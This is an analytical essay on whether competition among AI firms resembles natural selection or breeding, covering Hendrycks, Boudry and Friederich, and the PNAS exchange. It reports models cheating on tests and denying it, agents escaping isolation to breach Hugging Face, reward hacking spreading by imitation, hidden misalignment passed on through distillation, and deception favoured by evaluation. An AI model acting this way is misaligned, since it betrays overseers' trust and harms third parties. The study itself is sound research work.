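Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counts any action that goes outside a test's stated limits or breaks an explicit rule as cheating. It uses another AI system to read the records and treats the resulting rates as minimums because that system misses some cases.

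Users notice when an agent does too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. About 43 percent involve overeagerness, 17 percent destructive actions and only 6 percent reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and the people who post them aren't typical customers. The figures can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful. Reward hacking's share may be low only because it is harder to notice than destructive actions such as deleting a folder.

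Customers who complain don't necessarily cancel, either. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will make companies compete on safety as well as capability, InternetUA reports. The tracker is only days old, so it is too early to see any effect on sales. Gray Swan has some financial interest in such competition because, as Faisal notes, it sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself.

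Even well-informed buyers have little reason to select against harm that falls on others. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. According to Brennan and colleagues, about 700 of them then helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not a customer choosing among these agents. El and Zou make the same point about disinformation, whose costs fall mainly on the public unless a court holds the company liable.

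### What a successful firm passes on

Buyers' choices affect later models only to the extent that successors resemble the products that sold. Suppose the average product cheats in 20 percent of runs, but the average weighted by sales is 12 percent. If successors keep half of that 8-point difference, the next generation will average 16 percent. If they keep none of it, the purchases will have no lasting effect on the rate of cheating.

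Cheating rates don't seem very stable from one model to the next. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. A firm that wins customers with a trustworthy model may well be selling them a different kind of model a few months later.

Weights are the easiest inheritance to trace. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked fine-tuned models to their parents, the models they were built from. Models in the same family shared more features than unrelated ones. But siblings, models with the same parent, tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child independently changed 10 percent of its parent's features, it would share 90 percent of them with the parent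 and only about 81 percent with a sibling.

This is because developers tend to make the same changes. For example, models that support many languages often have descendants that support only English. Licenses drifted toward fewer restrictions, often in violation of the parent model's license. The study took these features from the models' descriptions, so it shows heredity in what developers declare about a model, but not how faithfully descendants inherit its behavior.

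Recipes and staff usually move between firms together, because much of a recipe is knowledge of what failed. Employees who leave to found a rival take this knowledge but not the weights. An acquisition can transfer the weights, recipe, staff and user data at once, but the firm can also lose a supplier as a result, as Cursor did.

Firms can imitate one another without any contact. Alchian expected them to copy rivals that succeed, but AI agents appear to be less selective. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". Among agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no earlier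 submissions to read, compared with 32 percent of the others. People who run companies may be more selective, but agents increasingly read and build on one another's work, and a practice can spread among them even after it fails.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, falls between imitation and copying the weights. Filtering the data doesn't always let a firm control what it inherits this way, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed everything except the numbers, and trained a "student" on them. The student named owls as its favorite animal in about 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent. In another experiment, they trained the teacher on insecure code, which gave it harmful tendencies, and also filtered out numbers with sinister associations.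 The student still gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. It seems to depend on the two starting with nearly the same weights, so that imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. If a firm distills a rival's unrelated model, its own model should therefore pick up mainly the traits visible in the text, which could still include cheating or a habit of pressing on without asking. Firms that build on the same open model are more exposed to hidden traits. Composer 2 and other models built on Kimi K2.5 share a starting point, so training one on another's outputs could pass on traits that nobody would find by reading the data, although extensive further training such as Cursor's might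 weaken the effect.

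## Is AI development closer to natural selection or to breeding?

Natural selection and breeding both keep some variants and drop others, but they tend to produce different temperaments. Nobody chose how wolves behave, while dog breeders have usually favored obedient dogs. If competition among AI firms works like natural selection, later systems may protect and spread themselves at people's expense, but if it works like breeding, they should mostly have traits somebody wanted.

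### The argument that selection will favor selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the case for the first possibility. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organization. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy weights, reuse data and designs, and imitate rivals.
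3. Some systems spread more than others. Being useful helps, but so does merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off.
4. Competition makes this selection intense, since companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't.
5. Intense natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the conditions that sustain altruism in nature will mostly be missing between AI systems and people.

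Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent just not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some illegal things, so it will tend to do better where it is unlikely to be caught. Hendrycks expects businesses to copy the second agent more often.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, which are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists musical genres, legal systems and car designs among the things that meet them. The argument's strength therefore depends mostly on the last two steps.

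Hendrycks argues that competition erodes safety, and cites as evidence how AI changed after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later replaced such programs with systems that learn for themselves, which performed better but were harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they would accept dangerous behavior, because nobody's safety depended on understanding a chess program.

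Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. He counts as selfish an AI that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed. By that standard, much ordinary commercial success is selfish, so the conclusion is not very surprising. The fear that people will lose control depends on narrower traits, such as deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown.

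Hendrycks argues in an appendix that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, even though people decide which systems to build and copy. He says developers choose what keeps them competitive, which is often not what they would ideally want. He adds that if one company removed selfish traits from its agents, others could still build agents that are more selfish and more successful.

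### Typical and marginal Darwinian processes

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 with *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think those conditions are too weak to support predictions about temperament. They draw on a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which places evolving populations on a scale from marginal to typical cases of Darwinian evolution.

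The scale has several dimensions, so Godfrey-Smith calls it a Darwinian space. One dimension is how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. A third is whether small changes to an organism usually make small differences to its success, which lets a population improve gradually. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are marginal too, since they copy themselves but don't mutate.

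Boudry and Friederich find several differences between AI development and a typical case:

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages, including rivals' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

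They consider the last row the most important. Even if engineers changed models at random, an intelligent person choosing among the results would determine which ones survived.

The other rows don't clearly count against Hendrycks's argument. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages share innovations freely, but they note that bacteria do this too, and bacteria evolve very effectively. Copying between AI firms makes them more alike, which weakens selection among them, but it can also spread a harmful trait through the industry in months.

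Deliberate variation makes AI development less Darwinian, but could also make it faster. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the AI researcher Luc Steels regards such variation as a reason for alarm, because an AI system could pass on what it has learned and improve its successors by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

Deliberate variation makes the outcome harder to predict from selection alone. Hendrycks's more precise version of Lewontin's conditions requires that inheritance not be biased toward particular changes. The earlier study of models on Hugging Face found such a bias in the changes developers made, which the Price equation counts as transmission.

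### Domesticated AI systems

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been more clearly domesticated than cats. People decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

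Many dog breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left unequal numbers of offspring, so they met Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He uses the broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his reasons for expecting selfishness come from cases in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

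This objection shows that selfishness does not follow directly from Lewontin's conditions, but it does not rebut Hendrycks's claim about what competition forces developers to choose to stay in business.

One could still describe dogs as selfish in a sense, by saying that a cocker spaniel's genes use floppy ears and soft fur to manipulate people. Boudry and Friederich consider this description harmless but pointless, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Such descriptions are more useful when no person is doing the selecting.

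They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Breeders can also get results they never wanted, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous after a breeding experiment reactivated a dormant gene.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI development is closer to breeding, because people select AI for usefulness and submissiveness. But it warns that submissive chatbots can still do harm by confirming users' delusions, which it reports has already contributed to psychosis and suicide. On this view, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 had been selected too strongly for submissiveness.

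### Safety under competition

Boudry and Friederich use two older industries to argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and an airline with a poor record can lose them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards. It now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

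But both industries operate under strict safety regulation, so they show that competition can coexist with growing safety when the rules and liability laws are strong, a condition Boudry and Friederich state themselves. Airline customers also have an unusually direct stake in safety because they are on the plane, whereas someone who hires an AI agent may not suffer at all if it breaks into a stranger's computer.

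Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between nuclear reactors and AI. Engineers know the main ways in which a reactor fails, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system with many uses will face many kinds of tests and rules. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. To this they reply that animal breeders worked for millennia without knowing about DNA, yet their choices weren't blind. Both replies give reasons to think an evolved drive to dominate is less likely, but they say little to reduce concern about accidents.

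### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* with Steels in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper is about AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

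Tierra, a program that simulates evolution, is one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem, as Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the paper. Small programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses which ones survive. Parasites have evolved there, and so have parasites of those parasites. Tierra is an ecosystem only within its protected environment, which the programs can't leave.

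The two scenarios combine two kinds of control that can come apart. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people take part in selection and whether they take part in reproduction. Applying the same grid to AI helps to locate the disagreement:

| | People choose what succeeds | Nobody freely chooses what succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **People make the copies** | A lab picks the model it thinks best | Labs copy whatever wins, as Hendrycks describes |
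| **Programs make the copies** | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction, so their definition puts the whole top row in the safe category, domesticated rather than feral. Hendrycks worries about the top right cell, where people do the copying but competition leaves them little choice about what they copy.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the earlier experiment in which coding agents rewrote their own programs. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determined which agents had descendants, so the agents were as domesticated as corn. He is right about the tests, but people also chose the criterion for the agent that cheated by removing the log markers, and the search still rewarded a trait they didn't want.

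### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues doubt that domestic animals are a good guide to AI. Farmers bred for milk, fur or the size of a corn stalk, none of which affects how easily people can control the organism. Developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, and people can control animals because people have more of that capacity.

Boudry points to chess computers, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But growing skill matters more for control in an agent that runs commands on a company's computers, because it can affect the people and software that supervise it, while a chess program can only choose moves.

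Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are openly released, and Müller and colleagues think the result is more like ecology than animal husbandry. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for addictiveness, or a criminal for skill at evading filters.

Boudry answers that this is still breeding, by many breeders instead of one. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes pulled the breeds in different directions. An addictive AI would be like a cigarette, harmful because somebody wanted to profit from it. The argument is persuasive for traits on which users disagree, but it does not apply to a trait that nearly all of them reward, such as finishing a long task without help, because many breeders with the same preference push in the same direction.

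PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism as a commentary, along with a reply dated July 2, 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because developers can test only what a complex system does, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that useful systems tend to be harder to control. As evidence that an ecosystem may not be far off, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or spread to other computers by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow evolution to start.

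They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that people have used this principle to block technologies that would have saved lives, including nuclear power and Golden Rice, which was engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He accepts that a risk of true catastrophe might justify special caution, but doubts that machine learning experts know enough about where goals come from to judge how large the risk is.

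The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Boudry expects someone will eventually release self-replicating agents, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban on doing so. Neither side thinks destroying such agents would be simple. Any method that killed most but not all of them would favor the survivors that resist it, as antibiotics do with bacteria.

They differ about how bad this would be. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He says parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. The exception he gives is humans, who drove many large animals to extinction, which he attributes to our superior intelligence. His reassurance therefore depends on the defenders' AI systems staying at least roughly as capable as the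 feral ones.

A reader of his essay added that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than wolves are, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system might similarly keep much of its trained behavior at first. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly its copies changed and how much the behavior hindered their survival and copying.

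### Does deception pay?

Boudry does not think that current language models deceive in the biological sense. When a moth's wings imitate a predator's eyes, its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry argues that a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. When a model lies in a test, it is continuing a story like those in its training data.

Some deployed models are retrained on users' reactions. Cursor did this with Composer, so replies that misled users could have become more common. Before deployment, a candidate model that fools its evaluators is more likely to be released and to become the starting point for the next version. Neither process depends on whether the model has interests of its own.

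Boudry also says deception hurts a model's prospects, since developers retrain models they catch deceiving. But developers can act only on the deception they detect. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Jonathan Eicher simulates populations whose beliefs each have a score on alignment tests and a true effect on the world. Repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs, which score better than their true effect warrants, until every member of the population holds them.

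*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar result for systems that design their own successors. People control fitness in this model, for example by deciding which systems get more computing power. If deceiving the evaluators raises a system's fitness, selection favors deception as well as ability. Both results assume that some deception raises fitness, so they can't show how common such deception is, but they do show that human control over reproduction is not enough to prevent it.

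Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this objection. They argue that an AI that hides its selfishness in order to survive must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct, but the original motive need not come from evolution, because training might produce an AI that schemes in pursuit of some other long-term goal. They set this possibility aside as outside their topic, and say that natural selection would not have caused the resulting disaster.

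### Are competing breeders free to choose?

Much of the dispute depends on whether developers could choose differently and stay in business. One useful test is to imagine replacing a developer's managers. If any managers who stayed in business would release the same model, competition is selecting the model, much as it did among Alchian's travelers. If more cautious managers could release a different model and still prosper, the managers are selecting it, as breeders do.

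The answer depends on how much slower careful firms grow. Suppose firms with lax safety checks start with 10 percent of the market, and their sales grow 5 percent faster per quarter than those of careful firms. They would need about 11 years to reach half the market. If their sales grew 20 percent faster, they would need only three years.

Suppose that once every three years, a scandal or a fine halves the lax firms' sales relative to the careful firms'. With the 5 percent advantage, the lax firms' relative sales grow by a factor of 1.8 over three years, so the penalty more than cancels the gain. With the 20 percent advantage, they grow by a factor of 8.9, and the same penalty still leaves them about 4.5 times higher than they started. Hendrycks also treats the intensity of selection as the main open question. He expects selection to be stronger when AI systems are varied and change quickly,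 and when companies or countries compete fiercely.

Competition can also dictate a choice without making the product dangerous. A dairy farmer with low prices and many rivals has little choice but to breed cows that give more milk, but the cows remain manageable because they don't need to defy the farmer to produce it. Hendrycks therefore needs to show both that competition constrains developers and that it rewards traits that weaken control. The collapse of accuracy in the simulated market that charged for tokens shows how such a trait could spread even if nobody pays for it. In AI agents, the nearest equivalent is probably a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task, which may come with the persistence that customers want.

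### Can tests of behavior reveal rare failures?

If a model passes all of *n* independent test runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. For a product that handles a million runs a day, developers would therefore need 3 million test runs without a failure to show that it probably fails no more than once a day, even if the tests resemble real use.

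Boudry replies that breeders have always been in this situation. People selected dogs by their behavior for thousands of years without knowing what went on inside them. The analogy is fair about ignorance, but a dog that unexpectedly bites someone injures one person, and the breeder can learn from it. The argument for treating AI differently is that a single failure could do a lot of damage before anyone can correct it, and that one model may be running in thousands of places at once.

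Developers can also inspect models more closely than breeders could inspect dogs, by examining every weight and recording all internal activity. Müller and colleagues assume that such inspection will not help much as systems become more complex. If interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks) produced a way to find rare dangerous behavior without first triggering it, their objection would be much weaker.

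### Observations that would favor each side

If Boudry and Friederich are right, unwanted traits should decline over successive generations once developers notice them, even on tests the developers have never seen. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition between companies has already improved models' scores on alignment tests. Higher scores are weak evidence by themselves, since training on similar tests can also raise them. A steady fall in serious incidents per million tasks would be much more convincing.

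If Hendrycks is right, a trait will persist across firms even though none of them wants it, and firms with a comfortable lead will be more cautious than those struggling to keep up. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, as a breeder would, but it lost relatively little by doing so because it had the previous version ready. Anthropic released models with two flaws that it had already described, and those flaws later contributed to real intrusions. This fits Hendrycks's account, although the company may simply have misjudged the danger.

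Comparing test results with later incidents would help settle the argument over rare failures. If nearly all serious incidents were of kinds that developers had already measured, and happened at about the rates they expected, that would suggest behavior tests were working. If the kinds or rates of incidents regularly surprised developers, that would favor Müller and colleagues.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody defines measurable thresholds for it. An agent that copies itself once to another computer has shown that it can reproduce, but a single copy is not yet evolution. To recognize an ecosystem, investigators would need to find a population of copies that meets Lewontin's conditions without anyone deciding which should survive. If the copies that remained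 after a cleanup were also better at avoiding the next one, selection would already be making them harder to remove.

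## Which level does most to produce goal-achieving behavior?

Some people attribute the persistence of AI agents to training, while others attribute it to researchers or competition. They can all be right, because "does most" has at least three meanings. A level can produce the detailed behavior, such as rereading the logs after a failed repair. It can set the standard for judging the behavior, such as whether the tests pass. Or it can be the level where a change would most alter the outcome.

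School exams show how these meanings differ. Students produce the answers by studying, and an exam board decides which answers earn marks. But if universities stopped looking at exam results, students' habits might change more than they would under any new syllabus.

Training runs produce nearly all the detail in a coding assistant's goal-achieving behavior, because they change the weights. The product team's settings add some, for instance by letting the agent try again after a failure. It is harder to say which level does most in the other two senses.

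### How much information each level can supply

Information theory offers a rough way to compare the levels. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, since about that many yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the choice.

| Level | Example | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Buyers favor one of 5 firms | 2.3 bits |
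| Release | A product team ships one of 27 candidates | 4.8 bits |
| Recipe | Researchers keep one of 1,000 recipes | 10 bits |
| Training run | Reinforcement learning scores a million attempts as pass or fail | 1,000,000 bits |

The estimate of one bit per attempt comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. In one experiment, they trained a model with eight billion weights on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could supply at most about 320,000 bits. They then froze the original weights and trained only about 3 million added ones, which worked just as well, as one would expect if the model had so little to store. On the same estimate, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

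Pretraining supplies far more information, because the model learns from every token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines puts such text at roughly one bit of information per token, so memorizing all of it would take about 10 trillion bits. Most of those bits concern facts and phrasing, and few relate to persistence.

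*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works even though a model may receive only a single score for an attempt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. One possible answer is that pretraining has already supplied the parts of the behavior. If a model can already follow any of 1,000 general strategies, ten bits are enough to specify one. On this view, much of an agent's detailed behavior comes from human writing and code, and reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model uses that behavior.

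The table understates in some ways how much information the upper levels provide. Selection happens repeatedly, so ten rounds of choosing among five firms could convey 23 bits. Researchers also learn more from a trial than which recipe won, because they read transcripts and compare scores. Even if these corrections multiplied the recipe's total by a thousand, it would reach only 10,000 bits, so the conclusion about detail would still hold.

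### Why one bit can redirect a million

The bit count doesn't measure importance. The decision whether to release a model is a single bit, but it can matter more than everything that happened in training.

Schulman's derivation gives a more specific reason to care about small choices at the recipe level. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update is the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. The direction depends only on the model and the attempt, so an update can't carry more information about the reward function than that one number does.

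With pass-or-fail scores, the limit is one bit per attempt, reached only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, each score carries about 0.08 bits on average. If it never succeeds, the scores carry no information. The limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. For example, an agent that is also trained to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt.

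So the million bits in the table are information about the researchers' chosen reward function, and the training run transfers that information into the weights. Suppose researchers have written two reward functions, one that rewards only completed edits and one that also rewards sensible questions. Choosing between them takes one bit, but the choice affects what the model learns from every attempt.

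Researchers also write the training recipes they choose among. A recipe's reward function can include thousands of tests, each reflecting what its writer considers a good solution. The log₂ N formula leaves out this information because it counts only the choice among finished options. Researchers may therefore contribute most through what they write, with selection among recipes adding a few bits.

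This fits what happened when Composer began asking questions instead of making edits. Training supplied the details of both behaviors, but the engineers' change to the reward function determined which one the company got.

### What economists found when they split productivity growth

Economists have a similar problem when they explain productivity growth. When an industry produces more from the same resources, its businesses may have improved, or better businesses may have grown while worse ones shrank. The first resembles what an AI firm does through its recipes and training, and the second resembles selection by the market.

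Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied two versions of this split to data on American factories from 1977 to 1987. They measured multifactor productivity (output relative to labor, capital and materials combined), which rose about 10 percent in the average industry.

| | Improvement within factories | Shifts between factories | Cross term | Entry and exit |
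|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by initial market share | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Weighted by average market share | 65% | 10% | None | 25% |

The cross term covers factories whose productivity and market share changed together. Suppose a factory with 20 percent of an industry's output becomes 10 percent more productive and its share grows to 30 percent. At its original share, the improvement would have added 2 points to the industry's productivity. The larger share added another point, which depends on both the improvement and the customers. The second method divides such gains about equally between the first two columns.

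The split also changes with business conditions. Under the second method, improvement within factories accounts for about half of the growth in downturns and 80 percent in upturns. It also depends on how a study weights producers. American steel mills cut many jobs as they became more productive, so a study that weights mills by hours worked records their improvement as a loss of share. A study of AI firms would have to choose between weighting by revenue, tasks or tokens, and the results could differ because a company that halves its prices could lose revenue while doing a larger share of the work.

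Later research found even less selection among existing firms. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied output per worker at 36,144 manufacturing firms in the years up to 2007. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. Industries varied widely. In textiles, the figure was 57 percent in France but negative in the other three countries. The data didn't reliably show when firms entered or left the market, so these figures omit entry and exit, which supplied a quarter of the growth in the American factories.

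Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether productive firms grow faster. In the median industry, productivity explained between 14 and 19 percent of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms tended to grow when they had just improved, but gained little from having long been efficient.

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) also found that recent changes were important among new American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but relative fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in exits. By contrast, *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity* compared several newer methods and found that shifts between businesses contributed significantly under all of them, though by varying amounts.

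### How far the productivity figures apply to AI

It would be premature to conclude from these studies that markets contribute little in AI and firms contribute most, although that is the studies' most obvious lesson.

The result depends first on what the researcher counts and over how long a period. Entry and exit matter more over longer periods because more of the original businesses have disappeared. In the American data that Foster and colleagues review, factories less than a year old had about 1 percent of the jobs, and those less than ten years old had 26 percent. Companies replace AI models much faster than they replace factories. A study that followed individual models for two years might attribute nearly all the change to entry and exit, while a study of the firms that made those models would attribute most of it to improvement within firms.

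Improvement within a firm can also be a response to the market. A factory owner may buy better machines because a rival has done so. If every firm responds to the same pressure by the same amount, market shares stay the same and the between-firm term is zero, even though competition caused the whole improvement. The term would also be zero if every AI company trained its agents to work longer because customers everywhere wanted this.

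Selection may also be stronger between AI firms than between factories, because a more efficient manufacturer needs years to build new plants, whereas an AI company can offer a better model to its rivals' customers as soon as it has enough chips to run it. The traits under selection differ too, since nearly every owner wants productivity, while an agent's willingness to proceed without asking has drawbacks as well as benefits. The economic studies therefore provide useful methods and a warning about definitions, but no percentage that applies to AI.

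### The case for training

People who consider training the most important level also have an argument that doesn't depend on the number of bits. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes the inner algorithm that plays a game such as Pac-Man from the outer algorithm that edits it. The outer algorithm never makes a move in the game. Similarly, a researcher who selects a recipe for its high scores may not know what strategy the model uses to earn them. If several strategies earn the same score, the details of training determine which one the company gets.

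*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that combined simulated natural selection with learning in neural networks. The procedure alone produced networks that performed about as well as an unoptimized baseline, but researchers could then rapidly fine-tune them to optimal performance. The outer process had made the skill much easier to learn without supplying the finished skill.

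That result suggests that inner learning produces the competent behavior, which supports the case for training. It also suggests that outer selection can have a large effect that no test of the untrained networks would show. The same may be true of choosing a base model.

### Competition that persists whoever takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, makes the best-known argument for looking above individual firms. Critch compares some social processes to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave.

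Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, where "agent" means any participant, including a person or company. In one of his fictional scenarios, companies automate management first, and the resulting software then takes over engineering. In another, they automate engineering first. Both end with a network of companies that operates without people and eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. In a third, governments demand more detailed reports from these companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

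Competitive pressure keeps the process moving in the same direction in all three, because companies that automate less fall behind. Critch concludes that fixing one AI system or shutting down one company may not be enough. He recommends both making individual systems safer and reducing the pressure on all of them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains in a comment as tkgilbert that the approach is to examine roles and market structure, such as monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at what particular firms do.

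The argument is persuasive about any single company that makes coding agents. If Cursor had never existed, programmers could have bought agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or others. It is less clear that competition explains why these products are similar, because AI companies also read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. They might have built similar agents even without much pressure from rivals.

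Competition to produce more also doesn't determine how companies spend their profits, which could differ greatly between two equally efficient companies. If protecting people costs little, a careful company could remain competitive, but Critch's scenarios assume that the cost is high enough to matter. He also cites research showing that companies in some industries have competed toward higher safety standards, so the effect of competition on safety depends on what it rewards.

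### A slow check on fast learning

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes an inner level that learns quickly from convenient signals that may be misleading, and an outer level that learns slowly from results that are hard to fake, such as death or bankruptcy, and removes inner processes that have gone wrong.

The outer process is slow because its feedback is poor. A company makes millions or billions of decisions before it goes bankrupt, and the bankruptcy provides only one bit of feedback, which isn't enough to identify the decisions that caused it. Reinforcement learning has the same problem on a smaller scale. Gwern quotes an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a program plays 100 games of Pong with 200 decisions in each. If it wins 12, training encourages all 2,400 decisions in those games and discourages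 the other 17,600, including many good ones. This works only because such mistakes tend to average out over thousands of games.

A DeepMind experiment combined the two processes. It trained 30 agents to play a team game in which each side tries to capture the other's flag. Within a match, the agents did most of their learning from frequent rewards for events such as picking up a flag. These rewards were easy to learn from, but an agent could collect them while its team lost. Between matches, the system replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more. The alterations could change the size of an agent's reward for each kind of event, so selection for winning also shaped the rewards.

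This is a good model of how a recipe and a training run relate, but it applies less well to markets. Gwern argues that companies vary and face selection but can't copy themselves, which is why the best-run company of 50 years ago has not filled the economy with its descendants. But a firm can copy an AI model's weights exactly, so selection among models could accumulate improvements in a way that selection among companies rarely does.

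Bankruptcy also reliably tests only whether a company can pay its bills. A firm whose agents harm strangers may never go bankrupt, and investors can keep a failing firm open for years. Market competition can therefore correct a training process that produces useless agents much more reliably than one that produces useful agents that sometimes act dangerously.

### Why development might favor bounded services

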